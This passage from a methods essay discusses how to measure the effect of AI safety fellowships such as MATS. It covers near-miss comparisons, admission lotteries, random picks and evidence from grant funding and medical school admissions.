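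Other studies have found modest effects on output. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that among applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), winning led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7% for research grants and 20% for postdoctoral fellowships. They suggested that the effect was small partly because rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The postdoctoral fellowships are more like a safety fellowship because they support early-career training. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* reports that these fellowships also raised the chance of winning later NIH research awards by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

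### Did rejection make people better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, and the two groups had similar records beforehand. Among those who stayed active in the NIH system, 16.1% of the near misses' papers over the next five years were in the top 5% of their field by citations, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

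Wang and colleagues tested whether the near misses did better only because the weaker ones had dropped out. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over ten years by 12.6 percentage points. To adjust for this, they removed winners who had published few highly cited papers and many others, until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still outperformed the winners, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the work of those who persevered.

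That test is convincing only if everyone who stayed after losing would also have stayed after winning. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) describe how this assumption could fail. Losers might return only when their recent papers have done well, while winners decide whether to return regardless of how their papers did. The returning losers would then be the most successful of all the losers. Removing the weakest returning winners would not make the groups comparable, because some winners as successful as the returning losers would never have reapplied.

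Their replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding line who later reapplied, losers again had more highly cited papers than winners. But among all applicants near the line, whether or not they reapplied, citations after the first decision were about the same in both groups. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that the apparent benefit of rejection came from differences in who chose to reapply. One of the paper's public reviewers noted that the original pattern seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

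The replication also found a much smaller Matthew effect than the Dutch study. Near the funding line, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers later won a grant from the same funder, with about a 9% probability that the true difference was zero or negative. Across all applicants, the figures were 26% and 15%, so most of the overall gap probably reflected differences between the applicants. The study did not follow people to other funders. Most of its programmes also had no strict line, so its estimates rest on stronger assumptions than the Dutch ones. Even so, a fellowship should not expect an effect as large as the Dutch one.

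A safety programme should therefore compare all applicants near its acceptance cutoff, including those who left the field. Comparing only the papers of those still working in AI safety would repeat the mistake. This comparison measures the difference between acceptance and rejection. If rejection discourages people, the harm to those who narrowly missed the cutoff looks like a benefit to fellows, even though that harm would not occur without the programme.

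### Are there enough near misses?

Thomas-Walters proposed applying regression discontinuity to past rounds of safety fellowships, using scores the programmes already hold. Programmes would not have to change how they admit applicants.

Small samples limit this comparison. Suppose a programme compares its 60 lowest-scoring admitted applicants with its 60 highest-scoring rejected ones, and about half of them enter the field. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was about 26 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point gap with the same probability takes about 390 people on each side of the cutoff. A full regression discontinuity needs still more, because estimating the slopes adds uncertainty. If scores are evenly spread across the band, it needs four times as many people, or nearly 1,600 on each side.

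Thomas-Walters acknowledged that most programmes would have too few people and suggested pooling programmes or simply comparing admitted people with near misses. The bias in the simple comparison would be small. In a pool the size of MATS's, the last 60 admitted and the first 60 rejected would differ by about 0.24 standard deviations in score. If the score correlated at 0.30 with later performance, the admitted group would have an advantage of about 3 percentage points even if the programme had no effect. With only 120 people, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so it makes sense to accept the bias and work on getting more people. Ten pooled programmes, each with 40 people on either side of the cutoff, would have enough to detect a gap of 10 points.

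This calculation assumes that one score decides who gets in, but MATS's composite score mainly affects which applicants reach the mentors, and few applicants near that cutoff get a place. If passing the cutoff raised the chance of a place from zero to 4%, and a place raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points, the success rate of applicants just above the cutoff would rise by only 0.8 points, and no fellowship has enough applicants to detect a difference that small.

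The mentors' own lists would provide better near misses. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people and MATS made 126 offers. If every offer went to someone on a list, 63 people whom at least one mentor wanted got no offer. MATS could compare them with the lowest-ranked people who got offers from the same mentors. Some of the 63 will have missed out only because a higher-ranked applicant accepted, which has little to do with their own ability. But a mentor's fourth choice may be clearly better than the fifth, and 63 people would support only a rough estimate. A more precise one would require several rounds or data from other programmes.

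Regression discontinuity needs the applicants just above and just below the admission line to be similar, but the line doesn't have to be arbitrary. Someone who had rated applicants for ML4Good pointed out that the line isn't arbitrary when a programme with no fixed number of places admits everyone above an absolute standard. The same person expected little difference between the last applicant admitted and the first one rejected. A bigger danger is that staff decide where the standard lies after seeing who is near it.

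### Near misses who get in somewhere else

Near misses may attend a similar programme, which hides part of the effect. If the programme effect is the same wherever people go,

observed gap = programme effect × (share of admitted people who attend − share of near misses who attend an equivalent programme)

If 95% of admitted applicants take up their place and 25% of near misses get into an equivalent fellowship, an effect of 20 points appears as a gap of 14 points between the two groups.

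Rejected applicants probably often join a later cohort or another programme. MATS reports that 567 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before (a table on the same page gives 569). Mentors ranked 86 of them, so some near misses from one round probably become fellows in a later one. Clay found that 139 of 647 alumni from nine fellowships (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards. Clay's figures cover only people who got in and mentioned it on LinkedIn, but they show that people often move between programmes.

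Of the 451 applicants whom the Medical Research Council had rejected at the final stage, Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 who had won an early-career award from another funder. These 45 were probably among the strongest of the rejected group, so excluding them would make the council's awards look more effective. The study still found no overall difference in publications or citations, though winners raised more research money and women who won had more citations than women who did not.

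A programme should instead keep everyone in the group they belonged to at the time of its decision. A near miss who gets in a year later remains a near miss in the analysis, and someone with several near misses counts once, from the first. The programme can then report both the raw gap in outcomes between the groups and that gap divided by the difference in their attendance rates. The raw gap is more useful to a funder deciding whether to support one fellowship among many, because other fellowships would still exist without it. A funder deciding how much to spend on fellowships in general needs the second figure.

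### What the comparison leaves out

The ML4Good rater also objected that near-miss studies measure the programme's effect on the wrong people, because the programme exists mostly for its three best participants and the last people admitted almost never end up among them.

Answering a similar objection, Thomas-Walters argued that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter AI safety on their own, so the fellowship may change less for them than for applicants near the admission cutoff. This is plausible if the outcome is whether someone enters the field. But if one person's research is worth as much as that of twelve others, getting that person started six months earlier could matter more than bringing in another average researcher. Neither side has data on this. Thomas-Walters accepts that the estimate applies only near the cutoff, and argues that it is still the right one for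 deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60. It is a poor basis for deciding whether the programme should exist.

People who turned down an offer could provide some evidence about the top of the range, because they were good enough to get in but did not attend. However, many will have declined for a better opportunity, so their later success would partly reflect that opportunity.

The design can also measure whether MATS gets people into the field sooner, which Ryan Kidd says is its main aim. Researchers would record the month each person started their first safety job and plot the share who had started by each date. Suppose fellows are 20 percentage points ahead of near misses throughout the first year, and the near misses then catch up completely. The fellowship would have brought entry forward by an average of 2.4 months per person (20% of 12 months), but a single check at 18 months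 would show no effect.

Retrospective studies also leave room for selective reporting. A critic in the same discussion noted that MATS could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was favourable. Publishing the analysis plan beforehand would help, but staff could still look at the data before writing it. It would be safer to commit to publishing the result and give the data on all applicants to an outside analyst who had agreed to the plan in advance.

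### Sharing the records

No results appear to be public yet from the comparison group that ML4Good said it would aim to add.

Kairos, a nonprofit that helps people move into AI safety and policy, is building a shared applicant database called Talent Commons. Its mid-2026 job advert *Head of Talent Operations* describes a consent-based system through which programmes such as MATS, GovAI and Horizon can find promising people in one another's applicant pools. Another Kairos advert, *Contract Software Engineer*, sought someone to design and build the database's data models and user interfaces, so the project was still at an early stage.

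Talent Commons is mainly for referrals, but it could make follow-up much easier. If several programmes contributed their decisions, researchers could see which narrowly rejected applicants had joined another fellowship, and could pool enough applicants near the admission cutoff for a useful comparison. The programmes would also need to contribute their scores and ask applicants to consent to research as well as referrals.

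Requiring consent could leave out rejected applicants who have given up on a career in AI safety, because they have no reason to join a database that might find them a job in the field. A study using the database would then overstate how well rejected applicants do and make the fellowships look less effective. Asking every applicant for consent before they know the decision would reduce this problem, because those who later lose interest would already have answered.

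Programmes could also pool results without sharing applicants' detailed career histories. For the replication study, each funder extracted its own data with a common script and shared only averages and totals for each applicant's publications. Fellowships could do the same, using a common definition of a safety job, a fixed follow-up date and scores measured relative to each programme's own admission cutoff.

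## Admitting some applicants at random

A near-miss comparison works only if the people just above and just below the admission line are alike in everything that affects their later work. If a programme draws lots instead, chance makes the two groups alike on average, even in qualities that nobody recorded. A programme can do this in two ways, and people who argue about randomizing admissions often mean different ones.

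In a *borderline lottery*, the programme identifies a group of applicants near the admission cutoff, admits some of them at random and tracks the later outcomes of the whole group. The difference in outcomes between those admitted and those not admitted estimates the programme's effect on applicants near the cutoff.

In the other design, the programme fills most of its places as usual but gives a few to *random picks*, who are drawn by lottery from the applicants it would otherwise reject. At the end, raters judge everyone's work without knowing how each person got in. The difference in ratings between regular fellows and random picks shows whether the selection process identified better researchers. The Army Air Forces did something similar when they trained pilots regardless of their test scores.

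| | Borderline lottery | Random picks from below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the programme change what borderline applicants go on to do? | Do the people selected do better work than the people rejected would have done? |
| Groups compared | Lottery winners and lottery losers | Regular fellows and random picks, all inside the programme |
| Obstacles removed | Unrecorded differences between admitted and rejected applicants | Range restriction, compensatory selection and missing outcomes |
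| Obstacles that remain | Small numbers, the choice of outcome measure, losers who get in elsewhere | Small numbers, the choice of outcome measure, mentors who treat random picks differently |

The winners and losers of a borderline lottery have nearly the same scores, so comparing their results provides almost no evidence of whether the scores predict performance. Random picks can provide evidence on both questions if the programme also tracks the rejected applicants it did not draw. Because the draw is random, the difference in outcomes between these two groups is a fair estimate of the programme's effect on people below the line (R₁ − R in the earlier notation). This works only for outcomes people can have without joining the programme, such as jobs and papers.

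An outside panel can judge final papers without knowing who wrote them, but it is harder to keep mentors from knowing which fellows were admitted at random. A mentor who chose three fellows and is given a fourth knows that the fourth was admitted at random. If the mentor gives that fellow less time, the fellow's work may be worse for a reason unrelated to ability. A programme could avoid this by assigning all the fellows in some streams centrally.

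### How many people a borderline lottery needs

Suppose that 35% of borderline applicants would end up working in the field without the fellowship and 50% would with it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The required sample size here is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167 people per group. A programme that admitted 10 applicants by lottery in each round and followed 10 who lost the lottery would need 17 rounds.

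Following lottery losers takes only the time needed to trace them, so the programme can follow more of them. If it followed 40 losers for every 10 winners, it would need about 107 winners, or 11 rounds. Even with an unlimited number of losers, it would still need about 88 winners, so it could finish much sooner only by filling more places by lot in each round.

J-PAL's *Randomization's capacity for flexibility* describes a larger lottery for a selective programme. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized evaluations of social programmes, designed it with Pursuit, which trains low-income adults in New York for technology jobs. Pursuit puts applicants through online assessments, a workshop, a team exercise and an interview. Only those it judged qualified after these stages would enter the lottery. Over several cohorts, two-thirds of them would get a place and the rest would form the comparison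 group. Applicants would consent when they first applied.

To have enough qualified people for the trial, Pursuit chose to recruit more widely rather than lower its standard, so that the trial would measure the effect on the people it normally serves. Lowering the standard would also have provided evidence about where it should be. The trial had not started when J-PAL described it.

In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers, two-thirds of the 189 people whom mentors had ranked. A random draw among those 189 would therefore have produced two winners for every loser. At that ratio, detecting a rise from 35% to 50% takes about 246 winners and 123 losers, so two rounds of that size would be just enough. The draw would also include the strongest applicants, whom a near-miss study leaves out.

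The trial would take at least two rounds. If 90% of winners took up their places and 20% of losers got into an equivalent fellowship, the 15-point effect would appear as a gap of 10.5 points between the two groups, and MATS would need about twice as many people in the draw. Mentors would also have to accept that any applicant they chose, even their first choice, might lose the draw.

### How many random picks a programme needs

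Suppose a cohort of 120 includes 10 random picks. The smallest gap in ratings that the programme has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(1/10 + 1/110) ≈ 0.9 standard deviations

With five such cohorts, the figure falls to about 0.4. Whether that is low enough depends on the expected gap, which depends on which rejected applicants go into the draw. The table shows gaps in standard deviations and assumes that the programme admits the top 8% on a score that has a correlation of 0.30 with later performance in the applicant pool.

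| Random picks come from | Gap in score | Gap in performance | Random picks needed | Cohorts, at 10 picks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | 2.0 | 0.61 | 24 | 3 |
| Rejected applicants in the top half of the pool | 1.3 | 0.38 | 60 | 6 |
| Rejected applicants in the top 30% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 105 | 11 |

Drawing from all applicants gives the quickest answer but a less useful one, because it includes people who clearly cannot do the work and would predictably do worse. A programme would learn more about its difficult decisions by drawing from people who passed the first screen, but this would take longer. These figures assume perfectly reliable ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the numbers in the last two columns roughly double.

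Finding the same correlation among regular fellows alone would take about 540 people, or four and a half cohorts of 120. Random picks therefore save little time, and none if the draw covers only the stronger rejected applicants. Their advantage is that they avoid the bias from compensatory selection, which can make a useful score look worthless among regular fellows however many cohorts a programme collects.

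The comparison tests the selection decision as a whole. To test a single predictor, such as a coding score, the analyst has to weight the random picks so that together they represent all the rejected applicants in the draw. If a programme draws 10 people from 1,380, each one represents 138 applicants, so one or two unusual people could determine the result.

### The Houston medical school

In 1979 the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students from among the applicants it had rejected. According to *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012), the school had rejected these 50 largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. DeVaul and colleagues (1987) compared them with the students the school had originally chosen and found no meaningful differences in dropout, academic or clinical performance,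 or honours through the end of medical training and one further year.

This case resembles random admission in that both groups went through the same training, but the 50 were not chosen at random. The strength of the evidence depends on where they stood in the school's ranking. According to an opinion piece in Education Week (2010), the school originally admitted 150 applicants from a pool of 800, and the other 50 came from the bottom of that pool.

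With 150 students in one group and 50 in the other, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.46 standard deviations. Suppose the school's ranking had a correlation of 0.19 with performance, Sackett and colleagues' average for unstructured interviews. If the 50 were typical of everyone rejected, the expected gap would be about 0.34, and the study would have had only a 54% chance of detecting it. If they were the lowest-ranked 50 of the 800, the expected gap would be about 0.65, and the study would almost certainly have detected it. The result is therefore weak evidence against the interviews if the 50 were typical of those rejected, and strong evidence if they were the lowest-ranked.

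The comparison is also limited to people who were good enough for a medical school to consider and who then had years of the same teaching, so it is not evidence that a school could drop its academic requirements.

### Selection and lottery in Dutch medical schools

The Netherlands provides a larger and better comparison. From 2000, applicants to medical school could get in through a school's own selection procedure or through a national lottery, in which better school grades improved the odds. *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school* (Stegers‐Jager, 2017) reviews the results up to the abolition of the lottery for the 2017–18 intake. Applicants who failed the selection could still win a place through the lottery, so some of them studied alongside the applicants the school had selected.

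To test the selectors' judgement, researchers have to compare selected students with those who tried and failed to be selected. Selected students did better in the early findings. In Rotterdam, they were 2.6 times less likely to drop out than students admitted by lottery, but the lottery group included people who had never attempted the time-consuming selection procedure. Later work in Rotterdam found that people who took part in the procedure dropped out less than people who did not. Some of the apparent benefit of selection may therefore come from students' willingness to go through the procedure.

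Vos, Wouters and colleagues (2019), in *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students*, separated these groups at a medical school in Amsterdam. To select students, the school first scored extracurricular activities and motivation, then used academic tests.

| Students who started in 2006–2009 | Number | Degree in three years | Degree in four years | Dropped out |
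|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 416 | 64.2% | 81.5% | 7.5% |
| Failed the academic tests, then won the lottery | 57 | 50.9% | 78.9% | 3.5% |
| Failed the first step, then won the lottery | 169 | 57.4% | 80.5% | 8.3% |
| Withdrew during the first step, then won the lottery | 42 | 42.9% | 71.4% | 16.7% |
| Entered only the lottery | 366 | 51.6% | 74.3% | 9.3% |

Vos and colleagues found no significant difference between selected students and either group of rejected students, and suggested that having a selection procedure mattered more than its content. That is a fair reading of the dropout figures, which hardly differ between selected and rejected students. The three-year figures are less clear. In the two rejected groups combined, 55.8% finished within three years, which is 8.4 percentage points lower than among selected students, with an interval from about 0.5 to 16 points. By the fourth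 year the gap was only about one point. The selectors may have had some ability to predict who would finish on time but almost none to predict who would finish at all.

Selection looked better at Maastricht. *Selection into medicine* (Schreurs, Cleutjens and colleagues, 2018) compared 401 selected students with 291 whom the school had rejected but who got in through the lottery. Applicants had submitted a portfolio, then taken aptitude tests and answered questions about filmed situations. Selected students did significantly better on 11 of 30 outcomes, including practical examinations in all three years, and another 15 differences also favoured them. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 30. Both groups had the same average school grade, 6.9 out of 10, so the procedure apparently captured something that grades did not.

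Schreurs and colleagues also tested the overall pattern by counting how many outcomes favoured each group, and obtained a P value below 0.001. This P value overstates the certainty, because the 30 results come from the same students and a good student tends to do well on many of them. Even at Maastricht, the groups did not clearly differ in dropout or in how many finished late. Those outcomes vary little at a school where nearly everyone graduates, just as employment in the field varies little among MATS alumni.

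*Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* (Wouters, Croiset and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence on performance as inconclusive overall. It cites an estimate that selection raised the share of successful students from 81.3% to 83.1%, or about six more successful students per school. The estimate uses the Taylor–Russell model, which combines the share of applicants who would succeed without selection, the selection ratio and the procedure's predictive validity.

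The small gain in the Dutch schools does not carry over to a safety fellowship. The schools admitted about 60% of their applicants, and about 80% of all applicants would have succeeded, so even good selectors had little room to improve on chance. The figures imply a validity of about 0.10. If a fellowship admitted 8% of its applicants, and 35% of applicants chosen at random would succeed, selection with the same validity would raise its success rate by seven points, to about 42%. A validity of 0.30 would raise it to about 57%.

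Wouters and colleagues nevertheless prefer a lottery, mostly for reasons of fairness, until schools have a selection procedure that does not disadvantage some groups. They argue that selection tends to favour applicants whose parents are educated or work in medicine, because these applicants can more easily find internships and advice, and that society needs doctors from many backgrounds. They also expect a rejection by lot to hurt less than one based on personal qualities, though they note that researchers have barely studied this. A school could accept these arguments and still believe that selection produces somewhat better students.

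### Lotteries for research grants

Some research funders now regularly use chance in their decisions. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial that awards its small grants by lottery among applicants who meet a quality threshold. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, compared applications to this scheme before and after the switch with applications to two of the Academy's fellowships. About 500 more people a year applied for the small grants after the switch. Applications rose from both more and less prestigious universities, and rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants. (The summary reports that applicant numbers rose in every demographic group but also that white applicants declined, which probably refers to their share.) Emond works for the Academy.

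The study concerns who applies, and it offers no evidence on whether lottery winners do better or worse research than the people reviewers would have chosen. It does suggest that announcing a lottery may change a fellowship's applicant pool. The programme's effect among people who applied to a lottery round might then differ from its effect in an ordinary round, and the extra applications would add to the screening work.

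The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly, drawing lots only between proposals near the funding line that its reviewers cannot rank against each other. The applicants who lose each draw form a comparison group that near-miss studies can only approximate. If a funder kept records of the winners and losers for long enough, it could measure how a grant affects borderline applicants without changing how it chooses anyone else.

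### The dispute over randomizing MATS

In the public discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, one critic, who compared safety programmes with global health projects, suggested that MATS randomize entry among its best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd replied that it could be useful to learn whether MATS was selecting people optimally, but that the benefit would probably be small. The critic answered that Kidd had misunderstood the proposal, which was meant to measure what the programme does for its fellows and would help little with selection criteria. Kidd had mostly been arguing against something like random picks, rather than the critic's proposed lottery among people MATS would be happy to take.

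Kidd wrote that mentors volunteer their time and decide whom to work with. MATS regards them as its main clients and cannot make them take fellows they do not want. This is a serious obstacle to random picks, which would include people no mentor chose. A programme could ask for mentors willing to take a random pick, but those mentors might not be typical. The obstacle is much smaller for a lottery among applicants whom a mentor has already agreed to accept, because the mentor would lose only the choice between, say, a fourth and a fifth preference.

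Mentors may also be worse at choosing applicants than they think. Dana and colleagues had 76 students predict other students' grades for a semester. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.31 after a 20-minute interview, compared with 0.61 when they used background information alone. Some interviewees secretly answered by a random rule for the second half of the interview, and the interviewers found those interviews just as informative. In a follow-up study, people who watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them predicted about as well with an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26). The interviewers were undergraduates, so the experiments do not show that experienced researchers judge candidates badly, but the results are a reason not to treat a mentor's confidence as evidence of good judgment.

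Kidd also noted that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and influential research, take 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme. Any study of long-term outcomes has this delay, which is long for someone who expects human-level AI within a few years, but the number of rounds matters more. At two rounds a year, a lottery with 10 places per round would take more than eight years, which is too long to be useful on Kidd's view of the future. Two rounds of a lottery among all the applicants mentors had ranked would take about a year, plus the follow-up. The delay matters less for random picks because a panel, which Kidd suggested as a possible short-term measure of impact, could rate their work as soon as the programme ends.

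Kidd's strongest point in principle is that weaker cohorts do harm when time is short, particularly if they waste the best mentors' time. The two designs weaken a cohort by very different amounts. Suppose again that a programme admits 120 of 1,500 applicants on a score with a validity of 0.30. If it fills the last 10 places by lottery among the 20 people nearest the line, those 10 fellows will perform less than a hundredth of a standard deviation worse, on average, than the 10 the score would have chosen. If it fills those places at random from all the rejected applicants, the 10 fellows will perform about half a standard deviation worse on average, lowering the whole cohort's average by 0.04.

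Raising the validity of the score from 0.30 to 0.35 would increase the average performance of every later cohort by about 0.09, so the experiment could make up for the performance lost by admitting some applicants at random. However, it would take at least three rounds just to show whether the current score works, and finding a better one would take longer. Averages may also understate the loss if most of the programme's value comes from a few mentors and fellows. MATS could reduce that risk by leaving its most valuable streams out of the experiment. Kidd's estimate of the loss also assumes that the present selection works well, which the random picks would test, and the loss would be small if the present selection turned out to work badly.

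One participant guessed that the ranking among the best 2n applicants for n places is largely noise. This is nearly true when comparing individuals. With a validity of 0.30, someone from the top 120 would outperform someone from the next 120 about 56% of the time, and with a validity of 0.50, about 61% of the time. But the two groups' average performance would differ by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so if the score works, a lottery among all 240 would lower the average performance of those admitted. A lottery limited to applicants near the cutoff would barely lower it.

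The same participant argued that a lottery is fair if the programme announces it in advance and is open about how little confidence it has in its rankings. The critic who had proposed the trial was less sure, since the best applicant might lose the draw. A programme can prevent this by giving places outright to its clearest choices and drawing lots only for the rest. The Dutch system did this by admitting everyone with a school average of 8 or more. Fairness is partly a matter of values, so results about later performance would not settle it. Asking applicants for consent helps, but someone who badly wants a place may not feel free to refuse.

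Another suggestion was to give applicants who lose the lottery a certificate confirming that they had reached the selected group. This would make the lottery kinder, and it would also help separate the value of the training from the value of the MATS name, which an ordinary trial would measure together. If both groups could show that MATS had considered them good enough to admit, more of the remaining gap between them would come from the mentoring, research and contacts. A funder interested in whether fellowships produce better researchers would prefer this version.

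Kidd asked what anyone would do with the result of such a trial. Kidd suggested it might help people compare fellowships with other uses of money, or lead MATS staff to work on something else. The critic thought it would also show which parts of the programme to change, for example if fellows got more jobs than applicants who lost the lottery, but not better ones. A single trial could show this only roughly, because it could detect only large differences in each additional outcome. The main result would matter more to funders, who can move money between programmes, than to a programme that expects to continue either way.

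Thomas-Walters argued that urgency is a reason to prefer the retrospective comparison of near misses, which requires no lottery and doesn't make any mentor take an unwanted fellow. A programme could do both, by tracing past near misses now and adding a small lottery at the admission cutoff in its next round. The critic had also proposed assigning applicants at random between two fellowships. Nobody would lose a place, but the trial would only show which programme was better. It couldn't distinguish two programmes with the same large effect from two with no effect.

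### Giving more weight to uncertain applicants

A lottery treats everyone in the draw alike, although a programme already knows a good deal about some kinds of applicant and almost nothing about others. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat hiring as a *bandit problem*, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns only about the ones chosen. An employer who always picks the type of person with the best record never finds out whether another type would have been better. The method they use adds a bonus for uncertainty:

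priority = estimated chance of success + bonus × uncertainty of the estimate

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 past fellows with machine-learning doctorates succeeded, as did three of six self-taught fellows. The estimated success rates are 60% and 50%, with standard errors of about 5 and 20 percentage points. If the bonus is one standard error, the priorities are 65% and 70%, so the programme admits more self-taught applicants. If only three of the next ten succeed, the estimate for that group falls to 38%, its standard error to 12 points and its priority to about 50%, and the programme goes back to preferring applicants with doctorates. If seven of the ten had succeeded, the programme would have discovered that it had been neglecting self-taught applicants.

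Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the idea on records of applications for professional jobs at a large American company. The exploring algorithm chose a more diverse group of interviewees than the company's own screening did, and they were more likely to be hired. A conventional algorithm, which favoured applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired, also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The researchers measured quality by whether the company hired the person. That is another decision by selectors, so the study does not show that the people chosen did better work.

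This approach would waste fewer fellowship places than random picks, because it admits unfamiliar applicants who have a reasonable chance of being good and stops doing so when the results are poor. Kidd mentioned that MATS already does something similar with mentors. Each round, MATS includes some "diversity picks" and uses their fellows' outcomes and feedback when choosing later mentors.

Exploration is also a weaker test of the existing score, because it yields few results for low-scoring applicants of a familiar kind. It also depends on quick feedback. An employer that interviews people every week can adjust its estimates continually, while a fellowship admits a whole cohort at once and may wait a year or more for outcomes. If mentors make the final choice, the self-taught applicants who get in will be the ones who impressed them in ways nobody recorded, so their success rate would overstate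 how well others with the same background would do. A programme could avoid this by reserving a few places for the unfamiliar group and filling them by lot from those who meet its minimum standard.
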